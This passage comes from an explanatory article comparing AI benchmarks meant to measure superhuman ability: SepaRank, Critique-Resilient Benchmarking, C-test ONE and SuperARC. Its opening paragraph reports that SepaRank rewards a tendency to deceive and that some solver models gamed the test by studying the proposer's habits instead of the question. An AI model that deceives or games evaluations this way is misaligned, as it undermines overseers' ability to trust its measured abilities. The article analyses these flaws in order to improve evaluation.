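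The SepaRank score therefore mixes reasoning ability with a tendency to deceive. The solvers predict what the proposer committed to, and in later rounds some ignored the question and studied the proposer's habits instead. For programs, this is easy to fix by running the program and using its real output, as Gould and colleagues do. But correcting a false commitment on a question in ordinary language would require the judge that SepaRank was designed to avoid.

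SepaRank scores also have no absolute meaning, because they are norm-referenced with AI models as the reference population. Step 5 makes the average score zero in every round, so the table could look the same even if all 11 models became much better at everything. A +1 in one year can't be compared with a +1 in another unless some of the same models play in both.

The essay *Measuring ASI* proposes having AI write an exam for people. A superintelligence would have to write questions that no human expert can answer, even with tools, but whose answers people can check. To rule out cryptographic tricks, the AI must also solve its own exam without the answer key. When the essay's author tried this in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both relied on questions that only their writer could answer. OpenAI's October 2026 proofs nearly meet the essay's conditions, but they answer open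 problems that people had posed.

### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

For questions that a computer can't mark, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer key with criticism. Its method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, counts an answer as correct if no critic can show a specific mistake in it.

One model writes a question and answers it. A second model may challenge both, and the question is dropped if the challenge succeeds. Otherwise, the second model gives its own answer. The first model must then accept that answer or point out an error, such as a step that doesn't follow or a counterexample to a claim. A panel of other models judges the criticism, and people decide the cases where the panel isn't unanimous.

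People can check part of an answer even when the whole is beyond them. A mathematician who couldn't vouch for a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether line 12 follows from line 11. Marro and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics. They report stable rankings that agree well with ordinary benchmarks, even when weaker models replace the human judges.

They estimate each model's strength with another relative of the Elo formula:

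P(answer stands) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is the strength of the model answering, α is the typical difficulty of the questions that the other model writes, and δ is how much harder this question is than that model's usual ones. As with Elo, only differences between scores matter. Marro and colleagues set the average β to zero, so the scores don't measure ability relative to anything outside the group of models tested.

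An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of questions and critics catch 90% of its mistakes, so 91% of its answers stand. Another model is wrong on 20% of questions, but its mistakes are subtle and critics catch only 40% of them, so 92% of its answers stand. The less accurate model ranks higher. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this and describe correctness as relative to the critics, the judges and how much effort they can put in. For proofs written in Lean, a computer check is clearly better. The method would be more useful in fields without such a check, but nobody has shown yet that it works there, and it can't work where a bad answer contains no specific error to point to.

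The test admits a question only if the author's own answer to it survives, so the test also can't get much harder than the strongest participant can handle.

### Difficulty in bits

All these methods count a question as hard because someone failed it. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) instead calculates how hard a question is before anyone tries it. In the test, C-test ONE, test-takers continue sequences. One of the paper's examples begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N. These are the first letters of the chemical symbols in order of atomic number, so the next letter is N, for sodium (Na).

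The measure of difficulty comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Imagine looking for the rule behind a sequence by trying every possible computer program, shortest first. There are about 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ bits. If the right one takes τ steps to run, the search takes up to about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The logarithm of that number is the difficulty:

Kt = ℓ + log₂ τ

where ℓ and τ belong to the program that makes the total smallest. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 20 + 10 = 30 bits, or about a billion steps of search. Each extra bit doubles the search.

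In an ordinary programming language, "first letters of the chemical symbols" would be a very long program, because it would have to contain the periodic table. Hernández-Orallo therefore uses a language model as the computer and plain English as the programming language. The length of a rule is the number of bits of surprise in its words:

length = −log₂ P(words of the rule, given the sequence so far)

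A phrase that the model gives a probability of one in a million has a length of about 20 bits. The running time is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model produces while working out the answer.

Making the test takes four steps:

1. A medium-sized model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes a rule in words.
2. The same model follows the rule several times, and the sequence is kept only if it comes out the same.
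3. The model looks for rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c ("the nth letter n times") or d ("one a, then every other letter twice"). More terms are added until no rival is about as short as the intended rule.
4. A small model, the reference machine, sees the start of the sequence together with a hint. If it produces the right continuation, the item is certified, and the hint that gives the lowest total sets the difficulty.

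The models taking the test see only the start of the sequence, and they must get the next five terms right.

A weak examiner can set questions for a strong test-taker because the examiner starts with the rule and only has to follow it, while the test-taker has to find it. The main reference model, Qwen3-14B, is small enough to run on one modest graphics card. Of 151 sequences, 107 passed the second step, 71 passed the third and 51 passed the fourth.

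Hernández-Orallo gave the 51 sequences to 12 models. Difficulty in bits had a correlation of −0.79 with success, so it predicts which sequences models fail. Most of that correlation seems to come from the length of the hint, because it is still −0.78 when the running time is left out. Even a crude measure of difficulty, how surprising the visible part of the sequence is, gives −0.68. The models' abilities in bits had a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only ten of the models are on the index, so the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.95.

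A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has an ability of about 160 bits. Its fitted success rate falls below one in three at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits the "supraintelligence window", meaning room to measure models stronger than any of the 12.

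The size of the window depends heavily on the reference machine:

| Reference machine | Certified items | Ability of GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardest item | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | about 160 bits | 380 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | about 152 bits | 187 bits | 9 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | about 239 bits | 190 bits | none |

With Phi-4-reasoning, a model of similar size from another company, the window almost disappears, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 match GPT-5.6 Sol. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that even the 190-bit window contains few items. An item may also be easier than its rating, because the procedure can't prove that no shorter hint exists, and an item with an overlooked short hint would be rated very hard.

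The bits are closer to an upper limit on difficulty than to a measure of the effort a model needs. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls from two in three at 129 bits to one in three at 190 bits. If it searched blindly, the 190-bit items would take 2^61 times as much work as the 129-bit ones, or about two billion billion times, so it obviously finds rules in some better way.

Unlike the other scales, C-test ONE lets its creators keep making new sequences above the level of current models and estimate their difficulty in advance, even if no person or AI can solve them yet. But nobody has given the sequences to people, so an ability of 160 bits doesn't show whether a model is superhuman.

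### SuperARC and the limits of sequences

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, start from the same theory but try to keep human culture out of the test, which uses sequences of digits, many of them binary. They estimate a sequence's complexity partly by running a huge number of tiny programs and counting how often each output appears, since simple outputs appear more often. A model has to predict the next digits, or write a formula or program that reproduces the sequence.

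Three AI models built to predict number series predicted the last digit of binary sequences with a hidden rule. The best was right 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached the 50% expected by chance. General chatbots tended to reply to complex sequences with a program that just prints the digits. Newer versions often did worse than older ones, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models need to be combined with symbolic methods to progress further. But the chatbots they discuss include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. They also compared the number-predicting models with their own complexity method, which can be expected to do well on a test built around it.

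Hernández-Orallo criticises SuperARC for using a fixed set of sequences and for not ruling out rival continuations. The second point seems more important, because a model that continues a sequence by a different but equally simple rule has not made a mistake. By the test's own theory, just printing the digits can be the best answer, because most short random sequences have no description shorter than the sequence itself.

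SuperARC keeps out culture, which makes it less dependent on what people know but also leaves out most of what language models are good at. C-test ONE includes that knowledge, but its scale depends on a language model trained on human writing, mostly in English and about Western culture. Both tests also depend on the choice of machine. In theory, changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but for short sequences that number can be larger than the complexity itself.

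Both tests also cover very little. Continuing a sequence tests only the ability to find a hidden rule, which matters in science and programming. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games, where the solution is a series of moves whose complexity can be estimated in the same way. It is much harder to see how the method could apply to persuading a voter or advising a client, because no fixed output would show that a program had found the solution.
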